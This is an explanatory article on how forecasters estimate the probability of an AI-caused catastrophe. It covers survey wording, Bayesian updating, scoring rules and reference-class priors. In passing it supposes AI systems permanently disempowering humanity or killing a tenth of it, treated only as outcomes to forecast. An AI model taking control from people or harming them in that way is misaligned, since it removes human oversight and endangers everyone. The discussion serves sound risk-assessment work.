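# Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe when AI progress itself was thought improbable

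## What an AI catastrophe estimate is a probability of

An AI catastrophe estimate is a probability, usually given as a percentage, that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster of some stated size by some stated date. AI researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and members of the public have all offered estimates. These are informally called p(doom), and people who quote one often specify neither the disaster nor the date. In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributes an estimate of 10% to 20% to the Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

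Forecasters must define how large a catastrophe is before they can estimate its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which collects the forecasts of a standing panel, sets the threshold at AI directly causing the deaths, within five years, of at least a tenth of the people alive at the start. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths. Unless qualified, "catastrophe" means this. Extinction, the death of every human, is a narrower outcome.

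### Frequencies and degrees of belief

People sometimes use "probability" to mean a frequency. The probability of heads is then the number of heads in a run of tosses divided by the number of tosses, and insurers price policies in much the same way. This definition runs into difficulty with single events, which philosophers call the problem of the single case. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is, and some events, such as a particular presidential election or Kennedy's assassination, can't be repeated at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) recounts that Richard von Mises, one of the main frequency theorists, accepted this limit and held that the phrase "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to one person. By that standard, a p(doom) is also meaningless, because it refers to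 a single event.

The other meaning of probability is a degree of belief, or how confident someone is. Bruno de Finetti, who did much to develop this view, measured it by betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if an event happens. If 10p is the price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, their probability for the event is 10%. Betting also shows why degrees of belief have to obey the ordinary rules of probability. If someone puts extinction caused by AI at 3% and extinction from any cause at 2%, a bookmaker can sell them a ticket on the first for 3p and buy one on the second from them for 2p. The bookmaker comes out ahead whatever happens, because every AI extinction is also an extinction.

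During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, but he could not have collected the winnings. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair for such a bet, whether or not any money changes hands.

Consistency is a weak requirement, though, because one person can put the probability at 0.001% and another at 90% without either contradicting themselves. Forecasters can also test rain forecasts by counting how many of the days given a 30% chance of rain were wet, but nobody can do this for an event that has never happened.

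Sometimes a theory supplies the probability. Physicists can say that a given radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, even if nobody has watched that atom, because a well-tested law covers all of them. AI catastrophe has no such law. The nearest substitute is a curve fitted to smaller disasters, and the blogger titotal shows how unreliable that can be in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found that the death tolls followed a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to the death of everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. But the data span about three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a slight downward bend in the curve would cut the estimate by a factor of a thousand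 or more. AI has caused too few deaths to fit even this kind of curve, and those deaths involved present systems rather than the ones people fear, so a probability of AI catastrophe can only be a degree of belief.

Such a belief can still draw on counts of past events. A forecaster picks a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and uses the base rate, which is how often the event occurred among them. The estimate depends heavily on the class chosen. A man wondering whether he will live to 80 belongs to the class of males, the class of non-smokers and many others, each with a different base rate. It is much less obvious which class a machine smarter than its makers belongs to.

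Most published estimates come from domain experts and superforecasters. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, usually AI or its risks. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. A 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Rose Hadshar described with the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 89 domain experts and 80 superforecasters. The two groups' estimates can differ greatly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried domain experts put existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters put it at 0.12%.

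### How evidence moves a belief

Bayes' rule fixes how far a degree of belief should move when evidence comes in. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so that 25% becomes odds of 1 to 3. The probability held before the evidence is the prior and the one held afterwards is the posterior. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

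where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* illustrates this with an everyday situation in which a couple, Andrew and Betty, have promised that one of them will collect a friend from the airport. Suppose Betty does one pickup in four, so the prior odds that she is driving are 1 to 3. The friend then sees the couple's red car pull in. If Betty takes that car on 90% of her trips and Andrew on 30% of his, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives even odds, so the friend should now think it 50% likely that Betty is driving.

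When a prior is low enough, the probability can stay low even after strong evidence. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of Marfan syndrome, which affects about one person in 15,000. A certain eye feature appears in 70% of people who have the syndrome and 7% of people who don't, a likelihood ratio of 10. Finding the feature multiplies the odds that someone has the syndrome by ten, but the probability is still only about 1 in 1,500. Similarly, someone who thought human-level AI almost impossible could multiply their odds by ten after an impressive result and still have a probability that felt like zero.

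### Two probabilities inside one number

That prior was about AI progress, and progress isn't catastrophe. An estimate of AI risk contains at least two quantities: the chance that AI reaches some capability by a date, and the chance of catastrophe if it does. With several possible levels of capability, of which exactly one will turn out to be the case, the total is a sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(level 1) × P(catastrophe | level 1) + P(level 2) × P(catastrophe | level 2) + …

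The upright bar means "given", so P(catastrophe | level 1) is the probability of catastrophe given that AI reaches level 1. Such a probability is called a conditional forecast.

Figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel illustrate the sum. In its mid-2026 round, the median expert put AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Earlier, the average expert had expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. Treating that share as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and every other outcome as slow, gives 0.23 × 10% plus 0.77 × 2%, or a little under 4%. The rapid scenario contributes more than half of that total despite its 23% weight.

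The weight is unreliable, however. A forecast of how panelists will vote differs from a probability that the event will happen, and readers objected when the Forecasting Research Institute presented one as the other. A comment under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute changed the wording.

Some organisations have estimated the two quantities separately from the start. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less) at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. It separately put the chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its future potential through loss of control over AGI at 15%, if AGI arrives by 2070. It offered $500,000 for analysis that would shift any of these estimates far enough. Since the chance of AGI by 2070 must lie between the 2043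 and 2100 figures, the fund's estimates imply an unconditional risk of between 3% and 9% from AGI built by 2070. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, made the same split for another funder, with one question on AGI by 2043 and another on catastrophe given AGI by 2070.

Some forecasts cover only AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This forecast does not measure how dangerous AGI would be. In a much-quoted survey result from 2023, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes clear that those answers were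 conditional on AI that outperforms humans at every task. Without that condition, the result is easily mistaken for a forecast of the total risk.

There was a dispute about this in 2016. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had a professional society ask 193 of its fellows only when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni's article ran under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

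Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked respondents whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" while being publicly worried. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about both the date and the risks of human-level AI. By Dafoe and Russell's account, more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered that earlier survey gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The question of risk hardly arises for the quarter of Etzioni's respondents who said "never", but the two-thirds who said "more than 25 years" could have held any view of the danger.

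### From 0.1% to 9%

Suppose someone gives advanced AI a 1% chance of arriving by a certain date, and gives catastrophe a 10% chance if it arrives. Assuming there can be no AI catastrophe without advanced AI, the risk of catastrophe is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. If the chance of arrival rises to 90% and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 9%.

This person has learned nothing new about how dangerous advanced AI would be. The whole ninetyfold rise comes from the first factor, which went from 1% to 90%. That change requires a likelihood ratio of 891, so either the evidence of progress is very strong or the 1% was a poor prior. Seeing what sort of AI has arrived might separately justify revising the conditional 10% up or down.

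Other values of the conditional risk show what a tiny first factor does to a disagreement:

| Probability of progress | Total if catastrophe given progress is 1% | Total if it is 10% | Total if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 9% | 45% |

In the upper row, three people who differ fiftyfold about the danger of advanced AI all put the probability of catastrophe at half a percent or less, so they have little reason to argue or to check their conditional estimates. In the lower row, the same three people put it at 0.9%, 9% and 45%.

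Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, reasoned from the upper row. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he said at a conference in March 2016, as Fortune (2016) reported. In a longer version of the remark, in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but said this was too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. That last point is about whether work now would be useful, which depends on how distant the danger is, and it might hold even if the danger were fairly probable. He didn't say in either remark how likely disaster would be once such machines existed, and for someone who placed them centuries away, that likelihood barely affected the total.

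### What an estimator runs into

The first difficulty with these estimates is their wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, depending on who is speaking. The answer scale also matters, because people asked for a percentage can give very different answers from people asked to complete "1 in X".

The estimator then needs a starting probability. titotal compares choosing one with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who has no idea of the population still knows that it isn't 20 billion or a few hundred, but a probability has no such obvious limits, and caution is a poor guide to it. titotal imagines a friend who is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to erupt in the next fifty years. The friend doesn't want to be 99% sure of anything and so says 5%, but the scientific figure is closer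 to 1 in 14,000.

An estimator who starts with a prior has to decide how far to trust it, given the track record of forecasts of AI progress, and how much to update it as new systems appear. Splitting the path to catastrophe into more steps can make an estimate look more precise than it is, because every extra step is another guess and errors in the guesses multiply. Asking other people helps only to the extent that they reached their answers independently. titotal describes how one prominent thinker's offhand 5% can become the respectable answer for a whole community as each newcomer defers to the last. Public statements are even harder to use. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while an airline passenger told of a 10% chance of a crash would get off the plane.

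Anyone acting on the estimate also has to weigh it against the size of the loss. At 800 million deaths, the threshold for a catastrophe, a 0.1% risk is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, and a 9% risk is an expected loss of 72 million.

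## Wording the question and the answer scale

A forecasting question about AI risk has to specify the outcome, the cause, the date by which the event must happen and any condition the forecaster should assume. Changing one of these can change the answer a lot. In mid-2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050. In the same survey, the median estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

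### Outcome and cause

Most of that gap comes from the size of the event. A major harm event required only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while a catastrophe required about 16 million times as many deaths. Forecasters most often expected major harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The threshold can also change which group sounds more worried. Superforecasters usually give lower figures than experts for extinction, but they put the probability of major harm at 70%.

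In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts' estimates were about twice those of superforecasters for a catastrophe from any cause, and six times theirs for extinction. The organisers counted a fall to 5,000 survivors as extinction. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, invited suggestions for later tournaments, and one reader pointed out that this definition requires 99.99994% of the population to die. The reader suspected that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 80 million and 800,000 people alive. The reader proposed separate questions for the thresholds in between.

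Humans could permanently lose control to AI without anyone dying. AI systems might make every important decision while people live comfortably but can't take the power back. Someone who thinks this is the most likely bad outcome could, without contradiction, answer 30% to a question about disempowerment and 2% to a question about deaths.

The cause is harder to pin down than the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, imagine a war between great powers in the 2030s, fought with biological and nuclear weapons and made worse by automated weapons systems, that kills at least 600 million people. AI contributes to those deaths, but few people would call it the direct cause. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a pathogen, AI would be a tool, and forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether to count the deaths. (At 600 million, the imagined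 war would also fall short of the 10% threshold, so it would drop out of many surveys whatever the answer about cause.)

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the risk at 15% by 2100, against 10% for catastrophe directly caused by AI. The institute also calculated each person's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks of their own. Two people could therefore expect the same wars and pandemics but report different AI risks because they define "caused by AI" differently.

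### Horizon

Extending the horizon can only raise the probability, so estimates with different dates need a common footing before anyone compares them. The simplest is a yearly rate. If the chance of catastrophe is r in every year, the chance of getting through T years without one is (1 − r) multiplied by itself T times. Setting that equal to 1 − P, where P is the probability over the whole period, gives

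r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% chance over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year. A forecast of 10% to 20% over thirty years comes to less, between 0.35% and 0.74% a year, though it sounds at least as alarming.

The formula assumes that the rate is the same every year, which is doubtful for AI. If the danger comes from systems more capable than today's, the risk is low until somebody builds them and may then jump. It could fall later if people learn to control such systems. Each safe year would also be some evidence that the danger was smaller than feared.

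The panel's answers don't fit a constant rate. The table shows its median expert forecasts of AI-caused catastrophe as yearly rates for each period between forecast dates, counting from mid-2026 and treating each date as the end of that year. The rates are rough because the medians for different dates may come from different people.

| Horizon | Slow progress: total so far | Slow progress: yearly rate since last date | Rapid progress: total so far | Rapid progress: yearly rate since last date |
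|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.22% |
| 2050 | 1% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.21% |
| 2100 | 2% | 0.02% | 10% | 0.11% |

The rate halves after 2050 with rapid progress, whereas with slow progress it peaks between 2030 and 2050, as one would expect if the dangerous systems arrive later.

The constant-rate assumption fails over very long periods. In the adversarial collaboration that Hadshar described, the worried group put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If those rates held for a thousand years, the totals would be about 94% and 1.5%. But when the groups answered a thousand-year question, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gave these results in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and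 experts think about existential risks*.

That question covered a broader set of outcomes, including AI halving the human population along with a large drop in wellbeing. The broader wording may account for some of the sceptics' jump to 30%. It can't explain why the worried group's answer was so far below 94%, because a broader outcome should have raised their answer. The worried group seems to expect most of the danger in this century, while the sceptics seem to expect most of it afterwards. Karger similarly concluded that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous.

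A question about timing can also fix either the probability or the date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked AI researchers for the year by which an advance would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both versions should give the same curve of probability over time, but the answers differed on every prediction question. The survey team averaged them.

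### Condition

The panel's median forecast for 2030 is about twelve times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. That gap may partly reflect things other than speed, because a conditional forecast can include the effects of whatever tends to accompany the condition. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) uses mask mandates to illustrate this problem. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths given a mandate, because governments are more likely to order masks when a pandemic is severe. Similarly, a forecaster who believes that only frightening accidents would persuade governments to regulate AI might think catastrophe more likely given strict regulation. The paper avoids this problem by asking about a policy that takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged.

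A condition can also rule out the ways a disaster might be averted. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development went on unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate afterwards was 70%. People who go to such a talk and have just heard its argument don't represent the general public. The wording also raised the estimates, since it counted disempowerment as well as death and asked people to assume that no one would intervene.

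### Percentages and odds

The answer format can greatly change people's estimates, even when the question stays the same. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates. When they asked for percentages, the median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The second figure is 600,000 times smaller than 2%. Taken literally, it means that AI is a third as likely to cause human extinction this century as a random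 newborn is to become US president.

The follow-up changed the answer format and also gave people a list of mostly improbable events for comparison. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which change mattered. One thought the format alone would be enough to shift the answers, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another suspected the examples were responsible, and proposed repeating the test with the same events written as percentages, and with odds alongside more common events such as a die landing on five. Until someone tests the two changes separately, neither median reliably shows what the public believes.

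Whether experts are affected matters more, because people quote experts' numbers as evidence. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity in the same discussion, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, which had not thought much about this kind of framing when designing the tournament. The employee expected a smaller effect on the participants, because most of the experts already had considered views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue accepted this but asked how much smaller the effect would be. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude instead of six, a 1% risk would still become 1 in 100,000. In the 2024 interview, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be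 too high or too low.

Morris explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight once somebody makes them think about it. A survey about extinction makes every respondent think about it, so the percentages they give may be too high, though the size of the error can't be worked out from this.

A coarse scale can also keep respondents from reporting very low probabilities. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the lowest option in a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". A respondent who thought the probability was one in a million had to choose that option and was counted as believing 1%. In an earlier American poll by Rethink Priorities, the most common answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. Some respondents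 who answered 1% may just have meant "almost certainly not".

One of Morris's readers suggested asking first for the order of magnitude (for example, whether the chance is above or below 1%, and then whether it is above or below 0.1%) and then for a more exact figure within that range. The institute was considering giving people a known risk, such as a lightning strike, and asking whether their estimate was higher or lower. The odds survey is a reason to be careful with that method, because the choice of known risks may raise or lower the answers.

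### Grading small probabilities

Grading the forecasts would eventually show which way of asking works best, but it works badly when the probabilities are tiny. Forecasters' usual tools are scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write the two main ones as

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

logarithmic score = ln(f)

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. A perfect score is 0 on both. The worst Brier score is 2, while the logarithmic score can fall without limit. Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they really believe.

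Suppose one person gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 0.0001%, a thousandfold difference.

| Forecast | Brier score if nothing happens | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic score if nothing happens | Logarithmic score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 1.996 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000000000002 | 1.999996 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |

If the event doesn't occur, the two forecasters' Brier scores differ by two millionths and their logarithmic scores by about a thousandth, which is still trivial. The logarithmic rule separates them clearly only if the event occurs, when the more confident forecaster does twice as badly. Someone who had said 0% would then score minus infinity and could never recover, whereas they could under the Brier rule. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the logarithmic rule for existential risks partly for this reason.

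They also discuss a proposal to penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, on the grounds that missing a real threat to humanity is the worse mistake. They reject it because it would give forecasters a reason to report higher numbers than they believe. They think the people using a forecast should account for the stakes afterwards.

More questions make it possible to test lower forecasts, but the number needed rises quickly. If a forecaster says one in a million on each of 300 independent questions and none of the events happens, the record is only just long enough to rule out a true rate of 1% at the 5% level. At that rate, the probability of seeing no events is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. (The probability that the rate was 1%, given the record, also depends on the prior.) Ruling out a rate of 0.1% to the same standard would take about 3,000 questions, and ruling out one in a million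 would take about 3 million. Questions about AI catastrophe are also far from independent, since a single development could settle many of them together.

Extinction adds a problem that asking more questions would not solve. As with the eclipse bet, nobody could collect the winnings. Forecasters can be paid only if humanity survives, so they do best by answering 0%, whatever they believe. A scoring rule that is normally proper, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, is therefore not proper here.

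### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant to avoid this problem by grading a forecast against other people's forecasts. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into two groups that don't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organiser can pay within days. If someone expects the other group to be skilled and careful, their best guess at its answer should be their own best guess at the truth.

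Karger and colleagues illustrate how this could fail with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. A forecaster who expects the other two to write 0 would lose the prize by giving a careful answer, so all three could settle on 0. They would have reason to answer carefully if Bob and Charlie knew that Anna would always do the work, and if everyone expected careful work to lead to the same number. The second assumption looks weak for AI because, by Karger's account, the participants in the adversarial collaboration spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and hardly moved towards each other.

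The best evidence for the method is an experiment from June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. In one group, they promised $100 prizes to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In a second group, the prizes went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a random draw, so accuracy did not affect their chance of winning.

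On the main measure, which used each person's central estimate, the median scores were −0.53 for the group judged by real outcomes and −0.52 for the reciprocal group, where lower is better. The difference was well within chance. The random-draw group scored −0.34. On a second measure, which covered the full range of outcomes each person thought possible, the reciprocal group did slightly worse, at −0.51 against −0.61 for the group judged by real outcomes. So judging people on how well they predicted skilled forecasters' answers worked about as well as judging them by real outcomes, at least for events less than a month away. Superforecasters had already proved themselves on short-range questions like these, but no comparable panel has a proven record on events that would kill a tenth of humanity.

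A second study asked questions whose answers can never be checked. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would prevent. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which could be checked. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual total was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the United States had recorded almost three times that many deaths by the end of September. Evidently, two independent groups of good forecasters can agree closely on one question and still make the same large mistake on another.

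After that study, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey, and seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at 15%, which is small compared with the disagreements about AI. The temptation to misreport could be much stronger on a question where people expect the other team to hold a very different view.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* praised the method but described several weaknesses that its inventors acknowledge. If a tournament includes many poor forecasters, the good ones will predict poor answers and everyone will converge on them. People also have an incentive to ignore anything they know that the other team probably doesn't, and two friends on opposite teams can agree on a number. The inventors suggest using large teams to address the problem of private knowledge. If each of 50 people has a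 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%. This works for facts that someone could look up, but it helps less with an unusual judgement about AI, which the other team may have heard and rejected.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants for their own forecasts and for their predictions of what others would say. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the people who predicted others best gave much lower risks. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at predicting others put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower numbers.

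Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate is likely to overestimate other people's estimates, whether or not their own is right. In the tournament, the people most convinced of the danger from AI did overestimate other participants' forecasts of it. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that skill at predicting others' forecasts may be an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting, and plans to test this by comparing participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

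## Choosing a starting probability for an event that has never happened

AI has never killed a tenth of humanity, so a count of past cases gives zero. A forecaster who needs a prior can use the frequency of some other set of events, or a formula designed for counts of zero. Both depend heavily on judgement, though the judgement is easier to miss with the formula.

### Rival reference classes

Biologists can estimate how often species die out. Their usual benchmark was one extinction per million species per year, which would give any one species a 0.001% chance of dying out in the next decade. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues found evidence in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (2015) that the true background rate is substantially lower.

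In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural hazards. If these hazards had a 1 in 14,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be about one in ten. The paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. But these limits cover only dangers our ancestors also faced, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, so they are of very little use for estimating the risk from AI.

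A much more alarming comparison is with species that met a more capable one. Neanderthals vanished about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe, and human activity has since driven up extinction rates for many other species. Someone who expects AI to relate to humans as humans relate to other animals could easily infer a probability of catastrophe in the tens of percent. But people tend to remember the species that declined or died out. Rats and pigeons have benefited from humans, and gorillas survive, though in forests that humans could clear. Unlike humans building AI, none of these species designed its rival. The comparison also assumes that the more capable rival already exists, so any frequency taken from it is a probability conditional on such an AI existing.

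People have predicted the end of the world many times, and every prediction whose date has passed was wrong, which suggests a starting probability near zero. How reassuring this is depends on whether the earlier predictors had comparable reasons, and a failed prophecy is poor evidence about a forecast based on how a machine behaves.

No invention has yet killed a tenth of humanity within five years, which suggests a low chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists. But scientific fields often build what they set out to build, which suggests a fair chance that advanced AI will exist. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, lists 11 such successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years.

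*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes because none of them bears on whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The essay concludes that governments shouldn't rely on the resulting probabilities. It also concedes that no reference class is ever clearly correct. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which insurers can tolerate, but the probabilities derived from the classes above differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

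### Counting the years without a catastrophe

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession to estimate a probability from a record of past outcomes alone. His example was someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. The rule treats each day or year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of the event, and starts by assuming that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

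For a given p, the chance of n trials in a row without the event is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all the values of p, that comes to 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m trials without the event is 1/(n + m + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials are clear, given that the first n were:

P(no event in the next m trials) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

P(at least one event in the next m trials) = m/(n + m + 1)

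Here is the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in the next ten years, treating each year as one trial and counting from three different starting years.

| Start of the count | Years without a catastrophe (n) | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | 4 | 10/15, or 67% |
| 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI | 70 | 10/81, or 12% |
| The origin of humans | 300,000 | 10/300,011, or 0.003% |

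All three answers use the same formula and the same fact, that no AI catastrophe has happened, but the choice of starting point makes the first about 20,000 times as large as the last.

Choosing which years to count means judging which years could have produced an AI catastrophe. Almost all of humanity's 300,000 years passed without computers, so surviving them is no evidence about AI. But the machines of 1956 couldn't have killed a tenth of humanity either. If the only years that count are those with AI more capable than any that exists today, then n, the number of years counted, is 0 and the rule gives 10/11, or 91%.

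Nobody should believe the 91%, because it comes from treating every value of p as equally plausible, which amounts to a 50% chance in the first year. Davidson makes this objection about AGI, noting that under Laplace's rule the researchers of 1956 should have given themselves a 50% chance of building it within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The unit of time shouldn't matter, but using two-year trials would change the ten-year figure to 83%, and using months would change it to 99%. The unit matters less when the record is long. Counting from 1956 in months gives 12.5% for the next decade, almost the same as counting in years.

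A forecaster could also count inventions. Counting a thousand major inventions, none of which caused a catastrophe, gives a chance of about 0.1% for the next one. If the forecaster thinks only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are comparable to AI, then n = 2 and the chance is 25%.

### Davidson's prior for advanced AI

Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy covers only the arrival of AGI. He asks what probability of AGI would be reasonable for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort and computing power went into AI each year, and that nobody had built AGI.

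His method keeps Laplace's trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The first is the chance of success on the first trial, which Laplace's rule fixes at 50%. The second is the start date and the third is what counts as a trial. The fourth controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Laplace's rule as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and Davidson lets the number of these "virtual successes" vary. After n failures,

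chance of success on the next trial = 1/(N + n/v)

where 1/N is the first-trial probability and v is the number of virtual successes. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100. With one virtual success, a hundred failed years reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 200. With ten, they reduce it only to 1 in 110, and with a tenth of one, they reduce it to 1 in 1,100. Davidson found the first of these the most sensible response to a century of failure.

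To choose the first-trial probability, he used several reference classes instead of relying on one.

| Reference class | Chance of AGI in the first year of research |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
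| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

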